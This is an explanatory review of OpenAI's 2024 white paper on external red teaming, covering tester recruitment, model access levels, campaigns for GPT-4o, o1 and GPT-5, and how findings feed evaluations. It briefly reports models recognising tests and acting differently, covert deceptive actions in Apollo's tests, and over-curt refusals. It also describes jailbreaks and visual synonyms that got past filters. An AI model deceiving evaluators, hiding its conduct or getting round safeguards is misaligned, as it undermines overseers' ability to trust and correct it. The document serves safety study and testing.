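# OpenAI's 2024 White Paper on External Red Teaming

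## What the paper is and what it means by external red teaming

Red teaming an AI system means testing it in a structured way for flaws, harmful outputs and ways to misuse it. In external red teaming, the developer recruits people from outside the company, such as chemists, security researchers or specialists in a region's politics, and gives them access to the system, often before its public release. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has used external red teaming since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company picks these testers, which versions of a model it gives them, what it asks them to write down and what it does with the results.

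Lama Ahmad, Sandhini Agarwal, Michael Lampe and Pamela Mishkin wrote the paper. Ahmad led OpenAI's external assessments of the impacts of AI systems, according to *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), OpenAI's write-up of her talk. OpenAI announced the paper on 21 November 2024, and Ahmad and her colleagues submitted it to the preprint server arXiv on 24 January 2025. They wrote it for AI developers, policymakers and people who build evaluations, and hope it will help them design better "campaigns", their word for scoped efforts to test a particular model, system or issue.

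The paper describes how OpenAI does external red teaming and explains the choices behind it. It reports no experiment, and it does not show how many problems outside testers found that OpenAI's staff had missed, or whether fifty testers do better than ten. It also has almost no figures. Those are in OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models on their testing, risks and mitigations. (A mitigation is a protection against harm, either trained into the model, like a refusal, or built around it, like a filter.) The paper's case for red teaming therefore rests on examples that OpenAI selected from its own testing.

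### From DALL-E 2 to o1

Ahmad and colleagues date OpenAI's external red teaming to DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022, though the company had made preliminary risk assessments for two earlier models, GPT-3 and Codex. In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2 before its release, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. It began recruiting red teamers for GPT-4, a language model, that August. More than 50 experts took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*.

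OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* describes both internal stress-testing and external expert red teaming of GPT-4V, which added image input to GPT-4. DALL-E 3 also had internal and external testers. For GPT-4o, which takes in and produces speech, OpenAI reported more than 100 external red teamers in 2024.

The paper's most recent example is the red teaming of o1, a family of models with improved reasoning. According to *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the OpenAI announcement that accompanied the paper, testers tried prompts about planning real-world attacks and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its mitigations should prevent. They also examined uses in natural science and the models' ability to do AI research.

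### The definition, and the order it came from

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) relays a history in which the US military used the term as early as the 1960s, with a red team modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team representing the United States. In computer security, it came to mean people who try to hack their own employer to find weaknesses. AI companies and policymakers then broadened the term further. By October 2023, it could cover any programme that let users see which prompts produced bad outputs, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023).

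Ahmad and colleagues take their definition from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this testing, but the order does not require such methods. The flaws it lists include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and limitations. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted at the time that this definition is broader than most security definitions, which centre on imitating an attacker.

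*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had used similar wording, defining a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by teams that "adopt an attacker's mindset and methods". OpenAI quoted that definition in the GPT-4 system card and acknowledged in a footnote that the term causes confusion and could give readers "false assurances". It said it was working towards clearer terminology, but kept "red team" for simplicity and because its collaborators already used it.

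By February 2024 OpenAI was using a different definition, taken from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defined red teaming as a structured process for finding "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The letter reads like an early draft of parts of the white paper. It includes in red teaming both deliberate attacks and ordinary, well-meant requests that lead to harmful results. It also includes whole products, such as GPTs, the customisable versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI red teamed although they contained no new model. The white paper keeps this broad scope by distinguishing an AI model from an AI system, which is one or more models plus the data inputs, software and interfaces around them.

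That breadth matters because one of the paper's main examples is GPT-4o unintentionally imitating a user's voice. This was a problem even without an attack, so a definition built around attackers would not easily cover it.

The definition also had legal effect, because the executive order directed NIST to write guidelines for red teaming and the Commerce Department to make companies developing the most powerful models report their red-team results to the government. In July 2024 NIST was still developing its guidelines and had released a first public draft on managing the risk of misuse. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Ahmad and colleagues submitted their paper to arXiv four days later with the passage on the order unchanged. OpenAI's method did not depend on the order being in force. The revocation removed the instructions behind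 both the guidelines and the reporting, but NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still gives the first sentence of the order's definition, now credited to one of the agency's own publications.

### Who does the testing, and with what

The paper distinguishes manual, automated and mixed red teaming. In manual red teaming, people write the prompts, interact with the model and judge its outputs. In automated red teaming, AI models or templates generate the prompts, and classifiers (programs that sort outputs into categories) sometimes grade the outputs. Mixed methods combine the two. For example, people might write an initial set of prompts that a model then expands. OpenAI uses all three methods, and outside experts take part in both the manual and the automated work.

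OpenAI also released a technical paper on automated red teaming the day it announced the white paper. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first have a language model produce a varied list of goals for an attacker, each with its own test of success. They then use reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, rewarding attacks that succeed and that differ in style from its earlier attempts. Against GPT-4 Turbo, an attacker trained only to succeed did so 96% of the time but with nearly identical attacks, while the full method succeeded 79% of the time with far more variety.

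The 79% counts any output that OpenAI's moderation software flagged as unsafe. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their specific assigned goals, the multi-step attackers succeeded about 3% of the time. The researchers also warn that an attacker trained against an automated grader may learn to fool the grader instead of finding real weaknesses. The method is therefore good at producing many working attacks but much weaker at exploring a particular risk chosen in advance.

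A red team is internal if it belongs to the company and external otherwise. Ahmad and colleagues say external testers work "sometimes in collaboration" with the developer, so their definition would also cover a stranger probing ChatGPT without permission. But the paper is about experts OpenAI brings in.

OpenAI's white paper describes two situations that favour internal teams. Early in the design of a campaign, staff can make the first observations and tell outsiders where to look. Staff may also have to do the testing where intellectual property or legal constraints make outside access impractical. The second condition is reasonable for a company to set, but it is open-ended. The developer decides what is too sensitive to show, and the paper gives no way for anyone else to check whether the exclusion was necessary.

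### The four purposes

Ahmad and colleagues write that external red teaming has helped OpenAI achieve four goals. One is discovering new risks, which may come from greater capability, a new medium such as speech, or a change in a model's behaviour. Their example is the GPT-4o voice imitation. They think outside testing is particularly valuable at this stage because no reliable benchmark exists yet, and nobody has enough experience with the new system to know what one should measure.

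Another goal is to stress-test mitigations by looking for inputs that get past them. The white paper's example is the "visual synonym", a harmless-looking phrase that yields an image the system should have blocked. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives the example of a user who cannot ask for blood and asks for "red liquid" instead. Red teamers found that visual synonyms got round DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

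The white paper cites the DALL-E 2 documentation for this episode but doesn't mention what happened later. According to the DALL-E 3 system card, visual synonyms also worked against early versions of that system. OpenAI concluded that filtering the words of a request is a weak defense against them and that a system needs several layers of protection. The example is good evidence that testers can find a vulnerability, but it gives little reason to think a fix will last into the next model.

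Outside testers also bring knowledge that a developer may lack, such as knowledge of medicine, law or a region's politics. For o1, scientists helped to judge how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments and where their limits lay. They also looked at laboratory safety. This work differs from hunting for visual synonyms, because a biologist who finds that a protocol would work has learned what the model can do, possibly without bypassing any protection.

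The last goal is independent assessment. Ahmad and colleagues argue that having outside experts contribute to risk assessment strengthens trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is the only one of the four goals without an example. They write only that the experts "provide input", which leaves the assessment itself with OpenAI. They barely discuss how independent testers can be when the developer recruits them.

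### A narrower meaning by 2025

Within a year, OpenAI was using the term "external red teaming" to cover less work. An early sign came in March 2025, when OpenAI (2025) described how it had tested image generation in GPT-4o. External testing began only after internal testing had assessed the model's raw capabilities. The outside testers came from OpenAI's own network and from the company Scale AI. They explored priority topics and used jailbreaks to try to bypass the safeguards. OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations into automated evaluations, which are repeatable tests that software runs and grades. These measured whether the system produced forbidden content and whether it refused requests it should have fulfilled.

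The explicit redefinition followed on 19 November 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A footnote there describes red teaming as work meant to "granularly stress test safeguards and provide data for evaluation development". The post is mostly about something else, which OpenAI calls third-party assessment and divides into three forms:

- In independent evaluations, outside organisations apply their own methods and reach their own conclusion about a capability. For GPT-5 these covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other areas.
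- In methodology reviews, outsiders examine how OpenAI measured a risk and do not repeat the measurement. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, because the tests required infrastructure that few organisations outside the large AI companies have.
- In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and report through surveys. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel devised biological scenarios and put them to a version of the model that refuses nothing. Its members then scored how far the answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

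The white paper's conclusion lists third-party assessments as a separate tool alongside external red teaming, but it doesn't define the difference. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues had treated third-party auditing and red teaming as different mechanisms and suggested that auditors might judge the quality of a company's red teaming.

The new definition keeps testing mitigations from the four purposes listed in 2024. It adds supplying data for evaluations, which the white paper discusses at length but does not list as a purpose. The outside organisations now handle independent assessment. The scientists who examined o1's biological protocols would probably count as expert probers today.

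It is less clear where the discovery of new risks belongs. Independent evaluations can be open-ended, but OpenAI describes them as covering key risk areas it can already name, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. A model unexpectedly copying its user's voice fits none of these areas. OpenAI may well still look for such surprises as part of red teaming, but its 2025 definition no longer mentions them.

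The change in vocabulary also makes documents from different years hard to compare. Ahmad and colleagues list autonomous capabilities among the priorities of the GPT-4 red team. The GPT-4 system card reports that the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The 2025 post says OpenAI's support for independent evaluations began with the launch of GPT-4, and presumably refers to the same test.

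## Designing a campaign: testers, model access and instructions

Ahmad and colleagues divide a campaign into four steps. OpenAI chooses the testers, decides which versions of the model they will use, gives them an interface and instructions, and afterwards turns their results into policy decisions and evaluations. The first three steps happen before testing starts and largely determine what the testers can find.

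### What to test, and who should test it

A campaign begins with threat modelling, which means working out what harm might occur and how. Ahmad and colleagues write that each area of testing should ideally start with a question or hypothesis: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" To decide which areas matter most, OpenAI considers where it expects the model to be more capable, what policy problems earlier models had and how people will probably use the system.

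The white paper doesn't include a worked threat model, but OpenAI published a summary of one in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts described, step by step, how someone might turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon. They called a step critical if an attacker could not skip it, several kinds of attacker would need it, and AI could do much of the work. Red teamers later received scoring rubrics based on these descriptions.

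OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early evaluation results and know how the company developed the model. Outside experts then make the list more specific or add to it. For biology, OpenAI's official threshold concerned novices who use AI to make known biological threats. Experts consulted during threat modelling added the concern that a model might help people who already have the skills.

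A weakness of this order is that OpenAI picks the outsiders to fit its own initial list. If nobody at the company suspects a problem, OpenAI may never invite the person best placed to notice it.

The white paper's appendix lists 16 areas of testing, among them the natural sciences, cybersecurity, privacy, law, elections, persuasion and a model's ability to replicate itself. Ahmad and colleagues give illustrative questions for each and expect red teamers to help shape them. Several questions concern where the model's abilities "meaningfully alter the risk landscape" in speed, accuracy, efficiency, cost or the expertise required. To answer these, testers need a baseline, such as what the same person could do with a search engine. Other questions are simpler, such as whether the model refuses requests involving violence and self-harm, or whether it is overconfident or invents citations in medicine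 and law.

Ahmad and colleagues describe the appendix as covering potential threat models for each area, but it has only the questions. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ends with the words "Particular sub questions of interest:" and lists none. OpenAI may have removed those questions to avoid guiding an attacker, though the paper gives no explanation.

The areas chosen for testing determine the mix of testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias in depictions of people, so a chemist would have been less useful. Some areas may not need human testers if a reliable benchmark already exists. Ahmad and colleagues suggest varying testers' professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages.

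### Where the testers come from

OpenAI used to select outside experts separately before each major launch. In 2023 it set up the Red Teaming Network, a standing group of specialists it could call on at any stage of development. In its call for applications, OpenAI (2023) listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and steganography (hiding messages) to child safety and linguistics. It wanted expertise, geographic diversity, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest, but did not require technical ability or experience with AI. Members might work as few as five hours a year. OpenAI paid them for their time on projects and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements.

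A standing network makes it easy to bring back people who already know how to attack a model. OpenAI recruited 16 members with biosafety-relevant PhDs to look for jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent, all of whom had taken part in its earlier biosafety red teams. Their experience is valuable, but using only returning testers is in some tension with the promise in the 2023 call to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns.

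Ahmad and colleagues also mention academic groups, specialist red teaming firms, and public challenges or bounties. A public challenge can produce far more attempts than a small panel. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported that participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to extract dangerous biological information and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. Bounties for biological jailbreaks have since become regular enough that OpenAI advertised for a specialist to run them alongside its biosafety red teaming.

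### Four levels of access

Testers can only find problems that exist in the version they receive. The white paper compares four kinds of access:

- A snapshot without mitigations is a saved version of the model from before OpenAI adds protections. Testers can look for emerging capabilities early enough to influence post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. But a model without post-training is harder to use and generally doesn't show everything it could do. OpenAI may also need extra engineering work to provide one.
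- A version with partial mitigations has some protections trained into it, such as refusals. Testers can try to get past these and can examine capabilities that post-training has added. The version still doesn't have the protections of the finished product.
- A pre-release version with model-level and system-level mitigations also has protections around the model, such as filters. It may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that would catch a persistent attacker, for instance by closing an account.
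- The deployed product has all its protections and any connected tools, so testers see what users see. The drawback is that users are exposed to a flaw while testers are still looking for it.

The table leaves out the "helpful-only" model, which became central to OpenAI's later testing. This version refuses nothing but has gone through post-training, so it avoids the main drawbacks of a raw snapshot. Ahmad and colleagues write that deeper access might help with "thorough capability elicitation", which means trying to draw out everything a model can do, but they assign this to other forms of risk assessment.

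### One question, several answers

Which version testers use matters a great deal for questions such as whether a model helps a novice with dangerous biology. Testers would learn little from a raw snapshot, because if it gave poor answers, they could not tell whether it lacked the knowledge or was just hard to use.

OpenAI gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts access to a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent for three to five hours each. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a 1-to-10 scale. They thought it could greatly help some users, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, by cutting days of research to minutes. They also thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and that some of the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

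OpenAI also ran an experiment with actual novices, using a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent. The participants included contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Each took one 60-minute quiz with search engines and another with both search engines and the agent. On questions about abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that there was no effect of that size. The agent may still provide a smaller benefit, and a written quiz doesn't measure whether anyone could do the work in a laboratory.

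The two exercises used different testers and different versions of the model, which could account for their apparent disagreement. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a launch candidate of OpenAI's model and a "railfree" variant, which came from the same checkpoint but had no learned refusals. One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The railfree variant achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The launch candidate refused the task, so testing it alone would not have shown whether the model could do it.

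However, a model with its refusals removed does not always score highest. When SecureBio tested GPT-5's reasoning model on questions about human pathogens, the ordinary version scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. The two versions were snapshots from different dates in July 2025, so the gap may have several causes, but it is still a reason to test both instead of treating the helpful-only score as an upper limit.

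Even testing the safeguarded pre-release version doesn't fully answer the novice question. OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need to probe the model for weeks or months, so account bans are an important defence. To test them before launch, OpenAI ran two days of red teamers' conversations through its enforcement process, and staff reviewed and banned the accounts. This partly fills a gap in pre-release testing that the white paper identifies.

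Some flaws are still found only after release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT agent but red teamed the released system. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI combined two software vulnerabilities with an attack on the AI. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but people were already using the product.

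### Instructions, interfaces and records

Testers' instructions may describe the model and its safeguards, list the priority risks, and explain how to use the interface and record results. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often leaves the instructions open-ended, which gives testers a better chance of finding a problem that nobody listed. More structured campaigns specify the domains, the threat models and the form of the findings, making it easier to compare results between testers or models.

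A campaign can combine open-ended testing with a structured comparison. For GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to explore how the model might help someone plan a violent attack. They chose what to try, but the interface showed answers from GPT-5's reasoning model and the older o3 side by side without naming either. The testers rated the newer model's answer as safer 65% of the time. In a separate biology campaign, testers had to get the most complete answers they could on ten fixed rubrics.

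Ahmad and colleagues describe three kinds of interface. An API, which lets software send requests directly to the model, suits people who want to run many tests or connect other programs. A consumer interface such as ChatGPT is closest to ordinary use. Specialised feedback platforms can show testers several answers at once, with set questions about them.

The interface also affects whom OpenAI should recruit. For a GPT-5 campaign through the API, OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biology-related fields. It chose about half of them for their background in computational biology, so that they could try using the model with biological design software. A tester without programming skills would probably have explored much less of the risks of that combination.

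A documented finding usually contains the prompt and the model's answer, or the whole conversation, along with a category and a risk rating. The tester also explains the rating and adds any context needed to understand the problem, so someone else can check the judgement and reuse the prompt. For ChatGPT agent, testers could attach several conversations that they thought were dangerous in combination to one submission. Ahmad and colleagues expect records to become more elaborate as models hold longer conversations and use more tools, since a single prompt and answer may no longer show what went wrong.

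### GPT-4o's four phases

The red teaming of GPT-4o in 2024 shows how OpenAI combined these choices. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 external testers took part from early March to late June. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, assess new risks and attack the mitigations as OpenAI developed them, with particular attention to speech. The last column of the table below matches each phase to the white paper's levels of access, which OpenAI published after the campaign.

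| Phase | Testers | Version and conversations | Inputs and outputs | Closest level of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints; single exchanges | Audio and text in; audio and text out | Snapshot without mitigations |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early mitigations; single and longer exchanges | Audio, images and text in; audio and text out | Partial mitigations |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates with improved mitigations; longer exchanges | Audio, images and text in; audio, images and text out | Partial, moving towards full mitigations |
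| 4 | 65 | Final candidates; longer exchanges in real time | Audio and video in; audio out | Model-level and system-level mitigations |

The match is approximate. OpenAI does not say whether there were any mitigations in phase 1. The phases add up to 170 places, so some people presumably took part more than once.

Testers used an internal tool for the first three phases. In phase 4 they spoke to the model through the voice mode of ChatGPT's iPhone app, which was close to ordinary use. Phase 4 did not include image output, as phase 3 had, so testers had access to fewer of the model's capabilities. None of the four phases tested a deployed product, and red teaming of the API was still under way when OpenAI published the system card in August.

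Starting small is sensible when a model is changing quickly and much of what testers find will soon be out of date. But OpenAI doesn't break down its findings by phase, so readers can't tell whether the ten early testers found problems that the later groups would have missed. OpenAI also changed several things at once between phases, including the model, its mitigations and the size of the group. The white paper has no data comparing different campaign designs.

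### Deeper access in 2025

For GPT-5, OpenAI organised its red teaming partly by interface, with separate groups of campaigns on an internal platform, through the API and inside ChatGPT. More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on them. OpenAI also gave organisations carrying out independent assessments early checkpoints and selected results from its own evaluations. Those working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested models both with and without mitigations. OpenAI describes this extra access as an exception for evaluations that need it. By default, assessors get models that are ready or intended for public use.

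Some assessors could also read the model's reasoning traces, the text it generates while working towards an answer. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach accordingly. In one case it correctly identified METR's test environment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 took covert or deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 28% for the helpful-only version. Apollo's tests are designed to provoke such behaviour, so neither rate estimates how often it occurs in ordinary use. Assessors would have had much more trouble telling an honest model from one that had recognised the test if they had seen only the final answers.

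METR also pointed out that the risks it assessed, such as a model sabotaging AI research, can arise before release, when the company uses the model internally or if someone steals it. If METR had found a serious danger of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access, whichever version it tested.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received the most extensive access that OpenAI has described. From May 2025 it tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. It also switched off individual mitigations and account bans so the institute could attack one part of the system at a time. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve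 model security* confirms that its staff had non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

The two teams met roughly every week, and OpenAI changed its safeguards between rounds of testing. The institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some concerned product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testers would miss such flaws if they examined only the model.

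The institute found a GPT-5 jailbreak that got past every layer of protection. FAR.AI, a research organisation that spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 through the API, found only a possible complete bypass, and it made the answers substantially worse. The institute's inside access may explain the difference, but so may its months of experience with earlier versions of the safeguards. The institute's results are good evidence that a weakness exists, but much weaker evidence of how easily a criminal would find it. According to OpenAI, an outsider developing the same attack would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account.

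The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners before launch, in addition to targeted red teaming for cybersecurity and biology. The white paper's table has no early-access stage between pre-release testing and full deployment.

### Matching the set-up to the claim

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks outside evaluators to be explicit about what their set-up can support, and distinguishes three kinds of claim. For a claim about what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible set-up, including the tools and computing budget a capable user would have. For a comparison between models, they should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each. For a claim about safeguards, they should attack as strongly as the relevant adversary could and report which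 protections were active.

Under the playbook, evaluators should also report how many results refusals may have distorted. In another pre-release report, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the items in two biology benchmarks. The models scored better on the questions they answered, so counting every refusal as a wrong answer would have understated their knowledge.

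OpenAI wrote this advice for third-party evaluations, but it applies equally to red teaming. The expert sessions with the helpful-only ChatGPT agent support a claim about capability, the side-by-side ratings of GPT-5 and o3 support a comparison, and the novice quizzes support a claim about safeguards. OpenAI did not always keep to such limits in its earlier reports. The GPT-5 system card cites OpenAI's novice test as evidence that users are unlikely to assemble dangerous information piece by piece over many sessions. That test appears to be the ChatGPT agent quizzes, in which participants had 60 minutes per quiz.

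## From findings to evaluations and release decisions

When a campaign ends, OpenAI has prompts, outputs and risk ratings from red teamers whose idea of harmful behaviour may differ from its own. Ahmad and colleagues write that staff sort this material by asking whether an existing policy covers an example and, if one does, whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change the behaviour they want from the model. OpenAI bases these policies partly on its usage rules for customers and on the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

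Many findings are harder to classify than a plainly harmful output. A tester may notice that a model works less well for some groups or is unpleasant to use, and there may be no content policy that covers this. Some policies are also hard to check from a single answer because OpenAI enforces them by monitoring accounts. Ahmad and colleagues accept that testers and the company will sometimes disagree about what is safe, but they describe no way for a tester to appeal. Whether a finding counts as a problem therefore depends largely on OpenAI's rules.

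### Turning prompts into automated evaluations

Expert testing is slow and expensive, and its results go out of date when the model changes. OpenAI therefore reuses testers' prompts in automated evaluations, which it can run quickly and cheaply on later versions. The testers' work shows which areas need such an evaluation and supplies harder, more unusual prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues' main example is DALL-E 3. During open-ended red teaming, testers found gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm. OpenAI picked some of these areas and had GPT-4 generate many more prompts based on the testers' own. A classifier built on GPT-4 then checked the results.

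In DALL-E 3, a language model receives the user's request and writes the prompt that goes to the image generator. The classifier judged from the text alone whether this language model had refused a forbidden request or rewritten it sufficiently. This test is fast, but a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a bad image, as the visual synonyms had shown. GPT-4 also both wrote and graded the prompts, so if it didn't recognise some kind of harm, it may have left it out of the new prompts and also missed it when grading. The human seeds reduce this risk, but only in the areas OpenAI selected.

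Sometimes a finding leads to a new question instead of a larger set of prompts. GPT-4's red teamers discovered that the model could encrypt and decrypt text. OpenAI then built evaluations to test whether one model could encrypt or compress a message that another could read.

### GPT-4o's imitation of its users

During GPT-4o's four-phase campaign, testing revealed that in rare cases the model began to speak in a voice like the user's. OpenAI has documented the history of this finding better than that of any other. In a recording that OpenAI published, the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and carries on the sentence in a voice resembling the red teamer's. OpenAI linked some cases to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, such as a cough or the background noise in a car.

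Ahmad and colleagues relate the problem to fraud and impersonation, but also to user experience, because the assistant should keep to the voice it was given. That behaviour was unusually easy to define and test, since OpenAI could compare the output voice with the one the user had chosen.

OpenAI trained the model on ideal answers spoken in a few preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it and blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match the chosen voice. The training did not eliminate unintentional voice generation. OpenAI still called it a weakness of the model and relied on the classifier to end the conversation when it happened.

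OpenAI reported that the classifier's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. This means about four or five of every hundred conversations it flagged contained no real deviation. Recall, the share of real deviations that the classifier catches, was 1.0 in both cases, so its only errors in the tests were interrupting conversations that had no deviation. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier was cutting off more non-English conversations than necessary.

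These figures come from OpenAI's internal tests, and precision in particular may not carry over to ordinary use because it depends on how common deviations are. If half of the test conversations contained a deviation, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal ones. If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, the same error rate would produce roughly 42 false alarms for every correct one. OpenAI did not publish the share of test conversations that contained deviations, so users cannot tell how close precision would be to 0.96 in their own use.

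The perfect recall is also limited to what OpenAI called "meaningful" deviations in a set of samples: other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and assorted human voices. The non-English figure combines roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages, and OpenAI warned that performance would vary between them. It had learned this partly from the red teamers, whose multilingual recordings showed that the classifier worked unevenly.

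Other GPT-4o findings had less complete solutions. OpenAI measured how often the model responded correctly when asked to infer things about a speaker, for example by refusing to guess someone's intelligence from their voice. Accuracy rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. Red teamers also got the model to speak false information and conspiracy theories, and worried that an emotional voice would make these claims more persuasive. OpenAI released the model without solving this problem, which it listed among the risks whose mitigations were "nascent or still in development", and pointed to its rules against deceiving people.

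### Conflicting results for o1

Red teaming can also produce results that support different conclusions. OpenAI (2024) published several such results for o1 in its system card of 5 December 2024.

In one exercise, members of the Red Teaming Network held free-form conversations with o1 and GPT-4o at the same time, without knowing which was which. They explored whatever risks they thought important and judged which model's answers were less safe. They rated o1 as safer in 59.75% of the conversations counted and GPT-4o as safer in 28.48%, with ties in 11.76%.

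OpenAI counted only conversations in which a tester judged at least one answer unsafe. This focuses the comparison on difficult cases, but the percentages do not measure how often either model was unsafe. A model could be "safer" in most of these conversations and still give a harmful answer in many of them. The testers' judgements were also subjective, and OpenAI did not report how many conversations it counted.

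OpenAI also entered o1 in a public challenge run by Gray Swan, where participants tried to obtain violent content, self-harm content and malicious code. For violence and self-harm, an attempt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation software scored the answer at least 0.8. Gray Swan's classifiers judged the code. The figures below are shares of all submitted attempts, and those for GPT-4o are approximate.

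| Challenge category | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 6% | 3.5% |
| Harmful output from images and text | 5% | 4% |
| Malicious code | 5% | 6% |

By this measure o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on harmful text and on combined image and text input, and slightly better on malicious code. OpenAI says o1 did worse because it gave longer, more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals, so more of those answers scored high enough to count as violations.

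The Red Teaming Network's results support this explanation. When testers preferred GPT-4o, one common reason was that o1 gave more detail in response to requests for dangerous or illicit advice. o1 also engaged more deeply with risky questions, such as how to attach a rope for rock climbing, where GPT-4o stayed generic. Still, a detailed answer is more useful to someone who wants harmful instructions, so a model that refuses equally often but gives more detail when it fails is more dangerous. The higher success rate is therefore not just a product of the scoring. OpenAI did not report separately how often participants got past the refusals, which would have shown how much of the gap came from detail. It also did not give the number of attempts, without which a difference between 4% and 5% is hard to interpret.

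Some disagreements were about policy. Red teamers sometimes preferred GPT-4o because o1's refusals were curt and left out resources or explanations. On some health questions, o1 avoided inferring personal traits that would have made its answer more useful. OpenAI had trained o1 to follow policies on such inferences, and acknowledged that the policies could conflict with the answers red teamers considered safer.

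OpenAI also ran automated tests with known jailbreaks, including some collected from human red teamers, and found o1 much more resistant than GPT-4o. This is compatible with the results of the public challenge, because participants there could adapt their attacks to the model, while the automated tests used a fixed set.

OpenAI ran the external red teaming on a near-final version of o1. It judged that the results still applied to the released model because the later changes were small improvements in formatting and following instructions. That may well be right, but OpenAI made this judgement itself, and it also decided how much weight to give each of the conflicting results.

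### Who decides

Ahmad and colleagues treat red-team findings as one input to risk assessment. They don't specify which findings, or how many, would stop a release. OpenAI sets those rules in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating severe risks and deciding which models the company may develop or release.

Under the version of its Preparedness Framework in force in 2024, OpenAI could release only models that it rated "medium" risk or below with mitigations in place. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff, reviewed the evidence and recommended a medium rating for GPT-4o because of the persuasiveness of its text. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The framework also covered cybersecurity and model autonomy, but not self-harm or ordinary violent content, so o1's weaker results on those two subjects in the public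 challenge did not directly affect its rating.

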